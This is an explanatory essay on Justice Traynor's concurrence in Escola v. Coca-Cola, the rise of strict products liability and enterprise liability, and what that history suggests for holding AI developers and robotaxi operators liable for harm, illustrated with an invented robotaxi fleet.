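# Traynor's concurrence in Escola v. Coca-Cola (1944) and enterprise liability for AI developers

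## Traynor's argument for liability without negligence

In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* (1944), the California Supreme Court ruled for a waitress who was injured when a soda bottle exploded in her hand. She had sued in tort, the area of law that lets people seek money for civil wrongs, and she won on fairly ordinary grounds. The case is famous because Justice Roger Traynor, who agreed that she should win, wrote a separate opinion arguing that a manufacturer should pay for injuries from its defective products even when nobody proves it was careless. No other judge joined him. *The Original Understanding of Strict Products Liability* (Pushaw, 2025) describes his opinion as still the only judicial endorsement of that rule in 1960. Traynor's own court adopted the rule in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), and most states followed. Writers on artificial intelligence now use many of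 his reasons, sometimes without naming him, to argue that AI developers should pay for the harm their systems cause.

### The accident, and the law that Escola faced

On 21 August 1941 Gladys Escola was restocking a refrigerator at Tiny's Waffle Shop in Merced, California. She had put away three bottles of Coca Cola when the fourth burst and cut her hand deeply enough to sever muscles, nerves and blood vessels. Workers' compensation paid her $42.60, which did not cover her medical bills and lost wages, according to Geistfeld's (2003) chapter on the history of the case, *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co*. The scar left her partly unable to do her job. She sued the Coca Cola Bottling Company of Fresno, which had filled and delivered the bottle, and a jury awarded her $2,900.

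Tort law mostly relied on negligence, which requires proof that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability requires no such proof, but for ordinary goods it was found mainly in contract law. Courts read into a shop's sale an implied warranty, a promise that the product was of decent quality and fit for its use. A buyer hurt by a bad product could sue on that promise without showing that anyone had been careless. But under the old rule of privity of contract, only the direct buyer could sue the seller, and the buyer in this case was Escola's employer. Sellers could also disclaim the warranty, as Pushaw notes.

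Privity had once been a barrier to negligence suits as well. On the usual account, that changed in 1916 with *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.*, where Judge Benjamin Cardozo of New York let a motorist sue the carmaker even though he had bought the car from a dealer. (Pushaw mentions that the legal scholar Alexandra Lahav disputes this account, arguing that American courts had routinely ignored privity defenses in such cases since about 1850.) Either way, by 1944 Escola could sue the bottler for negligence, but she had trouble showing what it had done wrong. A restaurant employee had thrown away the broken glass, and one of the company's drivers testified that he had seen other bottles explode and had no idea why. Her side told the trial court that it could not point to any specific careless act.

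### How the majority found negligence

She relied instead on res ipsa loquitur ("the thing speaks for itself"), a rule that lets a jury infer negligence from the kind of accident that happened. Chief Justice Phil Gibson, writing for the majority of the California Supreme Court, explained that the rule applies only if the defendant had exclusive control of the thing that caused the injury and the accident is of a kind that does not ordinarily happen without negligence.

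The bottles had been in the restaurant for at least thirty-six hours, so the bottler no longer controlled them when one exploded. Gibson held that control at the time of the alleged negligence was enough if the plaintiff showed that nothing had damaged the bottle since and that she had handled it carefully. The evidence allowed a jury to find both. Sound bottles do not ordinarily explode when handled carefully, so this one must have been defective when it left the bottler.

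Gibson still had to explain why a defective bottle implied negligence. The bottle might have held too much gas, or the glass might have had a flaw. The company alone charged the bottles, and bottles are not usually overcharged when people take care. For the glass, Gibson relied on testimony from an engineer at the Owens-Illinois Glass Company. Every three hours the glassmaker took a sample from each mold, about one bottle in 600, and held it for a minute at 450 pounds per square inch. Normal pressure in a Coca Cola bottle was below 50. The engineer called the tests "pretty near" infallible. Gibson concluded that new bottles were unlikely to reach the bottler with hidden flaws, so a careful inspector would see any flaw they had. The company also refilled used bottles without repeating the tests. Gibson wrote that if hidden flaws could develop in those bottles, the company had to test them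 or stop reusing them. A jury could therefore infer that somebody at the company had been careless, whether the gas or the glass was at fault.

Parts of Gibson's reasoning are weak. Testing one bottle in 600 can expose a bad mold, but it reveals little about an isolated flaw in any of the other 599. The company had also presented evidence that it took real precautions by regulating and checking the gas pressure and having staff inspect the glass at several stages. Gibson left the jury to decide whether that evidence defeated the inference of negligence, and Traynor focused on this step.

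### Six reasons for a different rule

Traynor opened by arguing that a manufacturer should bear "absolute liability" when it markets an article, knowing that people will use it without inspecting it, and a defect in the article injures someone. He gave six reasons over the next seven pages, unnumbered and somewhat tangled together.

Traynor argued first from prevention, writing that public policy demands "that responsibility be fixed wherever it will most effectively reduce the ..." of defective products. A manufacturer can foresee some dangers and stop others from recurring, which the public cannot do. But negligence law already makes careless manufacturers pay, so it is not clear what a stricter rule would add, and Traynor did not really answer this objection. Keating (2024), in *Is the Third Restatement of Design Defect a Defective Product?*, answers it for the later rule built on Traynor's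 theory by arguing that firms are better placed than courts to find ways of making their products safer. A firm that pays for every injury from a defect therefore has a reason to look for precautions that no court would have thought to require.

Traynor's next argument concerns insurance. He wrote that an injury can be an "overwhelming misfortune" to the person who suffers it, and a needless one, because the manufacturer can insure the risk and have it "distributed among the public as a cost of doing business". He added that such injuries strike haphazardly, but the risk of them is constant and general, so the protection should be too. This is an insurer's reasoning, since a company that sells enough bottles can budget for some injuries every year without knowing which waitress a bottle will cut. Traynor gave no figures and did not ask what insurance victims already had.

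Neither idea was new. *Roger Traynor, the Legal Process School, and Enterprise Liability* (Ursin, 2020) traces both to the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn. In pages of a 1930 casebook that Traynor cited, Llewellyn argued that the law should move losses onto a group able to distribute them, and place them where they would create the most pressure to prevent future ones. Ursin sees a source for Llewellyn's argument in the workers' compensation statutes of the early twentieth century, which paid injured employees without asking who was at fault. Such a scheme can spread losses and still pay very little, as Escola's $42.60 shows. Many lawyers thought courts should not be spreading losses at all. In 1939 Warren Seavey, a leading torts scholar at Harvard, praised Cardozo for never siding with the injured merely because a defendant could spread the loss. Twenty years later the torts scholar Robert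 Keeton warned of "runaway social engineering" by judges too taken with risk spreading. Keeton objected to judges spreading losses on their own authority, but he was happy for a legislature to do it, and later co-wrote a plan for car accidents that did so.

Traynor's next reason is that an injured person usually cannot identify the cause of a defect or rebut a company's account of its own care. Manufacturing processes are often valuable secrets, he observed, and even when they are not, most people could not understand them. In Escola's case, only the defendant's employees could have known how the bottle had been filled and inspected.

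Traynor made a related complaint about juries. Under California law, if a defendant's evidence of care was clear, uncontradicted and impossible to disbelieve rationally, the judge had to tell the jury that there had been no negligence. Traynor thought that in practice courts let juries find negligence however strong that evidence was, so a company that had taken proper care could still be held liable for negligence. He called it "needlessly circuitous" to impose liability without negligence while describing it as negligence, and argued that courts should say so openly if public policy calls for that result.

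He then argued that the law had already accepted strict liability in related areas. California made it a crime to sell adulterated food, regardless of fault, and the statute covered containers such as bottles. Traynor thought it might well apply to a bottle that explodes. Retailers were also strictly liable to their customers under the implied warranty, even though a shopkeeper cannot test the contents of a sealed package. The retailer could then recover its loss from the wholesaler or manufacturer under the warranty in its own purchase, so the manufacturer often ended up paying after two or three lawsuits instead of one. Traynor would have let the injured person sue the manufacturer directly.

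Privity normally prevented consumers from suing a manufacturer on a warranty unless they had bought directly from it. In food cases, courts had been getting around this requirement with fictions, such as that the warranty traveled with the goods or that the shop had silently assigned its claim to the customer. Traynor proposed to drop the fictions and treat the warranty as a strict liability in tort, separate from the contract of sale. This had some historical support, since suits on a warranty had begun as tort actions and only later became contractual. He also borrowed Cardozo's point that the dealer who buys a car from the factory is the one person who almost certainly won't drive it, so a rule that protects only the dealer leaves out the people who need protection. Traynor saw no reason to treat food differently from other goods, since they can also injure people when defective.

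Last, Traynor argued that makers' obligations should keep pace with changes in how people buy things. Mass production had replaced handicraft, and buyers no longer had the skill or the means to check what they bought. Advertising and trademarks had "lulled" them out of trying, and they now trusted the maker's name instead. This is a plausible account of consumers in 1944, but it fits Escola rather awkwardly, since she did not choose the bottle and was handling it for her job. *Commentary on Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co. of Fresno* (Chamallas and Finley, 2020) introduces a modern rewriting of the concurrence that keeps Traynor's rule and adds grounds he left out, including the safety of the women and minority workers who had recently entered the wartime workforce.

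### The limits he wrote in

Traynor's "absolute liability" is narrower than it sounds because it requires a defect. In his closing sentence, he adds that liability should be defined by the product's safety in "normal and proper use" and should not reach injuries that "cannot be traced to the product as it reached the market". An article from the Cato Institute quotes that sentence and gives the example that someone injured by a Coke bottle has no claim if she misused it or if somebody else shook or mishandled it.

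In modern terms this is strict products liability, under which a seller is liable for injuries caused by a defect in its product even if it was not negligent, though the victim must still prove the defect. Escola would still have needed to show that she handled the bottle carefully and that nothing had damaged it in the restaurant, as Gibson already required. Traynor's rule removes only the final inference, from a defective bottle to a careless bottler. But that inference was the weakest part of the majority's reasoning, and a bottler with good records and a good lawyer could hope to win by challenging it.

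### How much each reason can carry

Traynor never said which of his reasons were necessary to his argument. This matters because later writers tend to adopt only one or two of them.

Powers (1991), in *A Modest Proposal to Abandon Strict Products Liability*, asks whether each standard justification explains why the law has a special rule for products and applies it only to defective ones. Insurance explains this poorly, because heavy losses from disease, natural disasters and non-defective products deserve spreading just as much. Someone cut by a sound kitchen knife has the same medical bills as someone cut by a defective one. Prevention is also too broad a justification, in Powers's view, since strict liability could be used to press motorists to drive more safely as well. Powers finds that only the difficulty of proving negligence explains both limits. The carelessness behind a defective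 product usually happened inside the defendant's plant, before the victim had anything to do with it, and a defect is much better evidence of carelessness than an injury is.

This is a good objection to insurance as an explanation of the limits Traynor set on liability. It is a weaker objection to insurance as a reason for making the bottler pay Escola, because an argument that also supports broader liability still supports liability in her case. The insurance premise could therefore be enough to establish Traynor's conclusion, but only for someone willing to extend liability beyond defective products, and his limits show that he was not proposing to do so in 1944.

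The prevention argument could also justify strict liability by itself, if strict liability does make products safer. Powers thought the evidence on this was unsettled when he wrote. The warranty argument doesn't depend on such evidence. If the law already holds shopkeepers strictly liable and lets them pass the loss back to the factory, then letting the victim sue the factory is a modest step. Its one real extension is to people like Escola, who never bought the product. Geistfeld treats warranty as Traynor's legal basis for strict liability and the policy reasons as additional support. A judge who distrusted risk-spreading arguments could have joined an opinion based on warranty alone.

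The proof argument also justifies strict liability for bottles, though less decisively. It is strongest for manufacturing defects, where one item departs from its maker's intended design and nobody outside the plant can find out why. Design choices, by contrast, leave records that a plaintiff's lawyer can demand to see. Even for manufacturing defects, Powers would keep negligence law and presume carelessness whenever a product fails to meet its maker's specifications.

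The other two reasons do not justify liability without negligence on their own. In his complaint about juries, Traynor wants courts to be candid, but a court could also be candid by dismissing the case whenever a company's evidence of care is strong enough, and Escola might then have lost. Buyers who trust manufacturers no longer protect themselves, but a manufacturer could reply that it honors their trust by being careful, which is all that negligence law requires.

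Refuting the insurance premise would therefore not refute Traynor's overall argument. Even if every victim already had good insurance, his arguments from prevention, warranty and difficulty of proof would be unaffected.

Later writers attach two phrases to this opinion that do not appear in it. One is "enterprise liability", the principle that a business should bear the accident costs of its activity. In its full form, the victim does not have to prove even a defect. Ursin uses the phrase as today's name for the theory that Llewellyn and Traynor were developing, and Traynor himself wrote of "enterprise liability or social insurance" in a 1965 article. The other is "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can reduce the sum of accident costs and prevention costs most cheaply. Traynor's opening test sounds similar, but its criterion is who can reduce hazards most *effectively*, and he never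 weighed the cost of the precautions.

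## Strict liability for defects and liability for all accidents

Traynor proposed making manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defects. Writers often confuse this with the much broader rule of making them pay for every injury their products cause. Suppose a flaw in the steel makes a kitchen knife snap during ordinary chopping, and the broken blade cuts the cook. Under strict products liability, the manufacturer must pay, however careful its factory was. If the cook's hand slips on a sound knife instead, the manufacturer owes nothing, because a kitchen knife has to be sharp. Full enterprise liability would make it pay for both injuries, because both are costs of supplying the public with knives.

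Liability for all accidents can cost much more than liability for defects. Suppose a company sells a million knives a year. If ten blades snap and each injury costs $20,000, liability for defects adds 20 cents to the price of a knife. If another 5,000 people cut themselves on sound knives, at $2,000 each, liability for all accidents adds a further $10. The company can make blades that snap less often, but it can't do much to prevent slips except sell blunter knives. So most of that $10 buys accident insurance rather than safety, and many buyers will already have health insurance.

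Lawyers also use "enterprise" in two other senses, neither of which determines whether a victim has to prove a defect. Sometimes "enterprise liability" means industry-wide liability, where a victim sues a group of manufacturers because nobody can tell which of them made the product that hurt her. The California Supreme Court adopted a related doctrine, market-share liability, in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) for people harmed in the womb by the drug DES. Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) note in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* that most state high courts have refused to extend market-share liability to products such as asbestos, lead paint and tobacco. "Common enterprise" liability makes closely linked companies liable for one another's conduct. Industry-wide liability would help the cook if the broken blade carried no maker's name, and common enterprise liability would help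 if the maker had split its business among several companies.

### How the defect rule became law

Traynor won a majority for his Escola rule in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc.* (1963). William Greenman's wife had given him a Shopsmith, a combination saw, drill and lathe. He was using it as a lathe when a piece of wood flew out and hit him on the forehead. A jury awarded him $65,000 against the manufacturer, which objected that he had waited ten and a half months to notify it of a breach of warranty. Traynor held that the notice requirement did not apply to an injured consumer suing a company he had never dealt with. That was probably enough to uphold the verdict, but Traynor also adopted the rule he had proposed in Escola, almost word for word, now calling it strict liability in tort instead of absolute liability. He saw no need to repeat the reasons for it and cited his Escola concurrence,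 among other sources. All six of his colleagues joined him, including Chief Justice Gibson, who had written the Escola majority.

A year later he extended the rule to retailers in *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co* (1964). Chester Vandermark's six-week-old Ford had swerved off a freeway into a light post, and an expert thought the brakes had applied themselves. The expert listed possible causes, such as dirt or a wrong-sized part, but the crash had destroyed the evidence that might have shown which was right. Traynor held that circumstantial evidence could prove a defect, and that Ford could not escape liability by blaming a supplier or a dealer. The dealer was strictly liable too, even though its contract promised only to replace faulty parts. Traynor wrote that retailers belong to the "overall producing and marketing enterprise" that should bear the cost of injuries from defective products.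 He did use the word "enterprise", then, but in stating a rule about defects.

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, then included the rule in one of its Restatements, which summarize the common law for judges but do not bind them. Section 402A of the Second Restatement, published in 1965, covers "any product in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user, even if the seller took all possible care. William Prosser, who led the drafting, cited forty cases as evidence that courts were already moving this way. According to Pushaw, the Yale legal scholar George Priest checked the cases two decades later and found that only three clearly adopted strict products liability and five more possibly did. Even so, forty-one states adopted the rule within ten years of its publication.

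Section 402A did not define a defect. The snapped blade has a manufacturing defect, which is easy to recognize because the maker can compare the knife with its own specifications. But suppose every knife of this model has a smooth handle and no guard, so that a wet hand slides onto the blade. Each knife is as the maker intended, so any defect lies in the design. In a 1989 article, Priest argued that the drafters of section 402A had meant to cover only, or almost only, manufacturing defects, since 51 of the 54 examples in their comments involved such defects. Michael Green, another torts scholar, replied that most earlier cases happened to involve manufacturing defects, so the examples are weak evidence of what the drafters meant to exclude. Pushaw mostly sides with Priest but accepts that nobody can settle the question.

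Greenman doesn't fit Priest's reading very well. Priest classed it as a manufacturing-defect case, but the plaintiff's experts had testified that the Shopsmith's set screws were inadequate against normal vibration and that there were better ways to fasten the parts. If every Shopsmith had the same screws, the flaw was in the design. Traynor wrote of "a defect in design and manufacture" without separating the two.

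From the late 1960s courts applied strict liability to designs as well, and they needed a test for whether a design was defective. Some asked whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, and others weighed its risks against its usefulness. California allowed either test in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978), but later required the second test whenever jurors need an expert's help to judge the design.

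The Third Restatement (1998) gave the two kinds of defect separate rules. Liability for manufacturing defects stayed strict, applying "even though all possible care was exercised". A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks at a reasonable cost, and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The cook with the slippery handle would have to show, for example, that the maker could have added a guard for 50 cents without spoiling the knife. That is very close to asking whether a careful maker would have added the guard, which is the question in a negligence case.

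### Why design defects strain the argument

Traynor's reasons apply much better to manufacturing defects, such as the snapped blade, than to design defects, such as the slippery handle. Broken blades injure people at random and at a fairly steady rate, which is how he described the risk that a manufacturer could insure. A dangerous design is present in every knife the company has sold, so one lost lawsuit can lead to thousands more, and the company cannot count on good years to offset a few bad ones.

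To hold a knife maker strictly liable for a defective handle, a court must say what makes the handle defective. If it compares the handle with safer alternatives and their costs, it is applying something like negligence. If it does not, it has little basis for distinguishing a bad handle from a sharp blade, and it moves toward holding the maker liable for every cut.

Traynor saw at least part of this problem. In his 1965 article in the *Tennessee Law Review*, he suggested calling a product defective if it falls below the average quality of similar products, but he conceded that no single definition had proved adequate. Under his test, the snapped blade is clearly defective, but the cook's slippery handle is not if every company's handles are equally slippery.

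### Priest and Lahav on how the law changed

Priest's 1985 article, *The Invention of Enterprise Liability*, credits the judges' change of mind mainly to three scholars. Fleming James argued for decades that businesses should absorb accident losses and spread them, and his 1956 treatise gave lawyers many cases to cite. Friedrich Kessler attacked the standard-form contracts that large firms imposed on buyers, and Prosser turned both men's ideas into a practical legal rule. Priest thought the resulting theory rested on three assumptions: manufacturers have far more power than consumers over product risks, they can insure against losses, and they should bear the costs their products cause. He criticized the theory on the ground that these assumptions lead unavoidably to absolute liability.

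Keating (2017), in *Products Liability As Enterprise Liability*, disputes that conclusion. He argues that a business should bear the characteristic risks of its own activity, and users should bear those of theirs. The manufacturer would then be liable for the snapped blade, since the cook did nothing but chop. The principle is harder to apply when a cook slips while using a sound knife, because that risk is characteristic of cooking but also, arguably, of selling knives. Priest seems right about the insurance assumption, but the argument from control does stop short of liability for all accidents, because a manufacturer has far more control over its steel than over how customers use its knives.

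Other historians give less credit to professors. According to Pushaw, Kyle Graham found that Escola was one of a huge number of cases about exploding, shattered or chipped bottles, which gave lawyers an unusually clear argument for strict liability. Paul Rubin and Martin Bailey stress the role of trial lawyers, who organized after the war and stood to earn more from product cases.

Lahav (2023), in *A Revisionist History of Products Liability*, challenges the usual account of privity using reported state cases from 1850 to 1916. In 1896, for instance, the California Supreme Court let a tenant sue the maker of a folding bed that had nearly crushed him, although his landlords had bought it. If she is right, negligence was there from the start, and the law did not progress from no liability to negligence to strict liability. But she also finds that these courts did not argue for compensating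 every injury in order to spread the costs of industry. That idea came later, so Traynor's proposal was still a departure.

### Whether the expansion failed

In the mid-1980s, liability insurance suddenly became very expensive or impossible to buy for many American businesses, professionals and towns. In a 1987 article, Priest blamed the expansion of tort law. Insurers charge each member of a pool a premium based roughly on the pool's average risk. He argued that as courts widened liability, the differences in risk between members grew, so the safest members were overpaying and left to insure themselves. Their leaving raised the average risk of those who remained, which drove out more members, and some pools collapsed. Priest also thought liability insurance was a poor way to insure victims, because much of the money goes to litigation and to damages for pain and suffering, which people rarely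 insure themselves against. If he is right, Traynor's assumption that manufacturers can insure the risk becomes less true as liability expands.

Smith (1989), in a report from a free-market think tank in Michigan, similarly blamed courts for making risks harder to predict and less independent of one another. Smith also discusses a rival theory, that the insurance industry contrived the crisis. Many economists preferred a third explanation, in which insurers cut premiums while high interest rates made the money profitable to invest, then raised premiums sharply when rates fell and claims had reduced their capital. This explanation accounts better for the timing, since courts had been expanding liability for two decades and premiums jumped within about two years. Priest's theory better explains why insurers stopped covering some customers altogether. But it is not specifically a theory about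 defects, since towns and day-care centers were among the worst affected, and people mostly sue them for negligence.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argue more broadly that liability for widely sold products may not be worth its cost. They argue that companies already have reasons to make such products safe, because customers desert dangerous brands and regulators set standards. Many victims already have insurance, and for every dollar that victims receive, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses. Polinsky and Shavell illustrate the effect on prices with a widget that costs $10 to make and causes $1 of expected harm. If each side's legal costs average 40 cents per widget, the effective price is $11.80, and someone who values the widget at $11.50 goes without it, even though its true cost is only $11.

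Their evidence on safety comes from three industries:

| Product | Growth in liability | What happened to safety | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small aircraft | Manufacturers' liability costs rose from $24 million (1976) to $210 million (1986) | Fatal accident rates kept falling, but more slowly | Sales fell from 17,811 planes in 1978 to 1,143 a decade later |
| Cars | Litigation expanded during the period studied, 1950–1988 | No measurable effect on deaths | Lawsuits may have hastened some improvements |
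| Diphtheria, pertussis and tetanus vaccine | Lawsuits rose from about 2 a year (1978–1980) to 217 (1985–1987) | The vaccine stayed essentially the same | Its price rose twenty-fold, and over a million fewer preschool children received it |

These figures are worrying, particularly for the vaccine, where legal costs came to about five dollars for every dollar of compensation. They are weaker evidence about safety, because accident rates that have already fallen a long way may fall more slowly whatever the law does, and a modest benefit could easily go unnoticed in national statistics on car deaths. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that the literature is small and that market pressure and regulation may be unusually strong in these three industries. They also think the case for liability is stronger for products that are not widely sold, and for harm to strangers, who cannot respond by taking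 their business elsewhere. Escola falls somewhere in between, since the bottler's customer was the injured waitress's employer.

Goldberg and Zipursky call the evidence "surprisingly scant" and object that hardly any body of law could survive such a test. They also point out that the argument counts against ordinary negligence suits as well as strict liability, so it gives no particular reason to prefer negligence. That seems correct, because a negligence suit needs lawyers and experts too. But they offer little evidence of their own that liability makes products safer. Their main argument is that someone wrongfully injured by a dangerous product should be able to hold its maker accountable. Since they think every kind of defect implies fault in some sense, this supports paying the cook whose blade snapped, but not the cook who slipped while using a sound knife, because nobody wronged that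 cook.

The AI policy writer Dean Ball draws a warning from this history in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, a 2025 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He names Traynor, Prosser and the legal scholar Guido Calabresi among the leaders of a "liability revolution" that was supposed to make companies compete on safety. Ball thinks it brought expensive litigation, scarcer goods and an insurance crisis instead. He says advocates of AI liability now use the same arguments, that markets will not make AI safe, regulators cannot keep up, and companies can insure the cost. He objects that "we have tried this before" and failed. He suggests looking instead to negligence, the approach of SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care.

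The resemblance Ball sees is real, but parts of his history are wrong. He writes that under strict liability a consumer had only to prove that the product caused harm. That describes full enterprise liability, whereas Greenman and section 402A both require a defect, as some of his later paragraphs imply. His opening quotation, from Vandermark, also leaves out the defect requirement. It stops just before Traynor explains that the dealer is liable because one of its cars "proved to be defective", and Ball's bracketed insertions swap the plaintiff and the defendant. He also says that liability was mainly a matter of contract until the twentieth century, which Lahav's cases contradict, at least for mass-market products. He opens with a jury verdict over the weedkiller Roundup and claims that the World Health Organization (WHO) rates it an unlikely carcinogen. A WHO panel did reach that view about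 residues in food, but in 2015 the WHO's cancer agency classified glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient, as probably carcinogenic.

Ball did correct one mistake in a note dated 25 February 2025, which says that the Third Restatement moved design defects to a test of risk and utility that is "more like negligence". This matters more than he allows because, for designs, the law had already moved most of the way to the standard he recommends. Barker shows that this shift began well before 1998. Drake (2013), in *Tort Reform and American Political Economy*, concludes that the changes to liability lasted but that a backlash in the states thwarted the movement's larger goals. Ball also mentions successful reforms, yet says that the system he describes remains the law of the land.

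His examples of damage do not favor negligence either. Doctors' insurance premiums, closed day-care centers and missing diving boards come largely from areas of law where victims already had to prove negligence. American courts also never adopted full enterprise liability for products, so this history is poor evidence of how it would work.

Ball is more persuasive about new products. Insurers have no accident records for them, and lawyers can always propose a design the company did not choose. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* (2012) adds that courts find innovative products harder to judge than familiar ones, and may discourage a product because its remaining dangers are new, even if it is safer overall. A jury can judge a knife handle partly from experience, but it would depend almost entirely on experts to judge a new kind of machine. The Third Restatement's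 test does not remove this difficulty, since someone still has to decide whether the alternative design would have worked.

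## Loss spreading and the cheapest cost avoider, tested on driverless cars

Traynor's arguments from prevention and insurance both pointed to the bottler, which could test its bottles and insure against the ones that burst. In other accidents, the two arguments can point to different parties. The Yale legal scholar Guido Calabresi, a former student of Fleming James, began to separate the two ideas in a 1961 article, complaining that "to say 'risk distribution' is really to say very little". Geistfeld (2014), in *Risk Distribution and the Law of Torts*, finds three meanings of the phrase in that article: the effect of liability on how resources are used (for instance, by making a dangerous product's price include the cost of the injuries it causes), the spreading of losses, and a fair division of burdens.

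Loss spreading means dividing the cost of rare, severe injuries among many people. A $100,000 injury can ruin one person, but divided among a million customers it costs each of them ten cents. Spreading the cost doesn't prevent the injury, and the idea of the cheapest cost avoider is about whether it should have been prevented. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Calabresi treated preventing accidents, spreading their costs, and keeping down the cost of running the system as separate goals.

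In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff turned the cheapest cost avoider into a test for courts. Under the Learned Hand test, a defendant is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent, so the court has to work out which precautions were worth taking. Under the test Calabresi and Hirschoff preferred, the court decides only who was in the best position to compare the cost of precautions with the harm they would prevent, and to act on the result. That party pays for the harm whether or not any precaution was worthwhile, which gives it a reason to get the comparison right.

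A Louisiana case, *Arnold v. Reuther* (1957), shows that the party best able to spread a loss can differ from the one who could have avoided it most cheaply. Mrs. Arnold hurried into Canal Street in New Orleans without looking, and Mr. Reuther's car hit her as he turned left. The court held that Reuther, being human, could not have reacted in time. Suppose a robotaxi hits her instead. The company can spread the cost of her injury over millions of fares, but she could have prevented the accident just by looking. Her health insurer might spread the cost more cheaply than she or the company could, but it could not have prevented the accident.

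### An invented robotaxi fleet

A hypothetical robotaxi company drives 100 million miles a year and causes 100 injuries, each costing $100,000. A sensor upgrade costing $3 million a year would prevent 40 of them, saving $4 million, so a careful company would buy it. Nobody can prevent the other 60 at a reasonable cost.

Under negligence law, the company owes damages only to the 40 people the upgrade would have protected. If half of them can prove their case, the company expects to pay $2 million, which is less than the upgrade's $3 million price, so it skips the upgrade. Under strict liability, the company pays for every injury, so spending $3 million on the upgrade saves it $4 million in damages.

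| | Negligence, half the valid claims succeed | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the upgrade | $0 | $3 million |
| Injuries | 100, costing $10 million | 60, costing $6 million |
| Damages the company pays | $2 million | $6 million |
| Losses left to victims and their own insurers | $8 million | $0 |
| Injuries plus prevention | $10 million | $9 million |

The company passes the remaining $6 million on to passengers, which adds 6 cents a mile to fares, and the upgrade adds another 3 cents. The 40 injuries the upgrade prevents illustrate the cheapest-cost-avoider argument, and the 6-cent increase illustrates loss spreading. If there were no upgrade to buy, only the loss-spreading argument would apply.

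Strict liability in this example means full enterprise liability. Strict products liability would help these victims much less, because they would have to prove that the lack of the upgrade made the cars' design defective, which is much like proving negligence.

### Proposals to make carmakers pay

Vladeck (2014), in *Machines Without Principals*, proposes strict liability for the small group of crashes that nobody can trace to a defect. He thinks ordinary products liability can handle a failed sensor or a badly designed braking system. In his example of an untraceable crash, Mrs. Arnold again darts out in front of a car, which has instructions to avoid hitting people no matter what. The car could brake hard or swerve into a wall, which its occupants would probably survive, but it brakes gently and hits her.

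Vladeck gives four reasons for making the car's creators pay. People injured through no fault of their own deserve redress. The creators can absorb the cost or spread it through prices. Strict liability avoids expensive lawsuits over a fault that nobody can find. A predictable rule may also encourage innovation more than an unpredictable one. Spreading the cost through prices is Traynor's insurance argument. Vladeck cites Traynor's opinion in Greenman twice, but never Escola.

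Vladeck's four reasons don't include prevention, and it would be hard to add. Nobody can say which precaution would have prevented an unexplained crash, so the proposal rests mostly on loss spreading. Vladeck does worry that suppliers of sensors and software will have less reason to improve them if the carmaker alone pays, so he would extend common enterprise liability to every company that helped build the car. His example also fits his first reason poorly, because Mrs. Arnold was careless.

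The legal scholar Kyle Logue goes much further in a 2019 article published by the Cato Institute, proposing that carmakers pay for every crash "arising out of the use" of their vehicles, including cars with human drivers. Victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect, but they would probably recover only medical costs, lost income and property damage. The article mentions neither Traynor nor Escola, and its main argument is about prevention. Carmakers would adopt any safety feature that saved more than it cost, without guessing what a jury would think. Car prices would also include the cost of crashes that nobody can prevent, so people would buy fewer cars where the benefits did not justify that cost.

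This plan leaves some gaps. When two makers' cars collide, the crash arises out of the use of both, and Logue does not say how the makers would divide the cost. He acknowledges that exempting older cars could make them much cheaper than new ones. That could keep the most dangerous cars on the road longer.

Logue's 2026 article *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* sets three conditions for enterprise liability. The business must be the cheapest cost avoider that liability can influence. Liability must have little influence on what consumers do. The risk that remains after sensible precautions must be insurable, which requires injuries to be mostly independent of one another. Logue thinks AI systems that cause physical harm meet all three conditions, and he sketches a federal compensation scheme modeled on workers' compensation. Officials would award fixed benefits, including some for non-financial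 harm, and victims would lose the right to sue under state tort law.

His second condition helps with Mrs. Arnold. She can avoid the accident more cheaply than the company can, but the fear of being hit by a car already gives her a strong reason to look. If that fear doesn't make her look, a hospital bill that her insurer would mostly pay probably won't either. But the company will respond to a $4 million bill.

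The third condition is more doubtful for driverless cars. Human drivers make mistakes separately, but a fleet runs on shared software, so a bad update could cause many crashes in one day. *Assessing the Insurance Role of Tort Liability After Calabresi* (2014) lists correlated risks among the factors in how well tort liability works as insurance. A fleet operator can at least take its cars off the road after the first few crashes, which a carmaker with a dangerous fuel tank cannot easily do. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect worries about insuring AI liability to prove exaggerated. They point to cyber insurance, which also started small and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. The comparison is encouraging because cyber insurers also face correlated risks, since one software flaw can expose many companies to hackers at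 once.

### Whether the extra insurance is worth buying

Many of the 60 people whose injuries nobody could have prevented already have health or disability insurance. Under strict liability, they also pay for the company's liability insurance through their fares. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that mainstream tort theory ignores this duplication. He writes that many scholars expect AI's opacity to make negligence and defects too hard to prove, and conclude that businesses should be strictly liable. He accepts that strict liability might reduce accidents for this reason. But the people it protects are worse off if the safety gain is smaller than the increase in what they pay for insurance. His view may influence courts because he is the reporter for a project on civil liability for AI at the American Law Institute, which produced the Restatements.

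In the invented fleet, strict liability reduces the total cost of injuries and prevention by $1 million, from $10 million to $9 million, but raises the damages the company pays by $4 million, from $2 million to $6 million. If delivering each added dollar of damages costs more than 25 cents in premiums, paperwork and lawyers, the gain disappears. Polinsky and Shavell put the legal costs of ordinary product cases at more than a dollar for each dollar that victims receive. At exactly a dollar for each dollar, the negligence system costs $12 million in all and strict liability through the courts costs $15 million.

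A compensation scheme like Logue's might do better, because nobody would have to argue about fault. If negligence claims still cost a dollar for each dollar paid, the scheme could spend up to 50 cents on each dollar of benefits before it became more expensive. So the choice between courts and an administrative scheme could matter more than the choice between strict liability and negligence.

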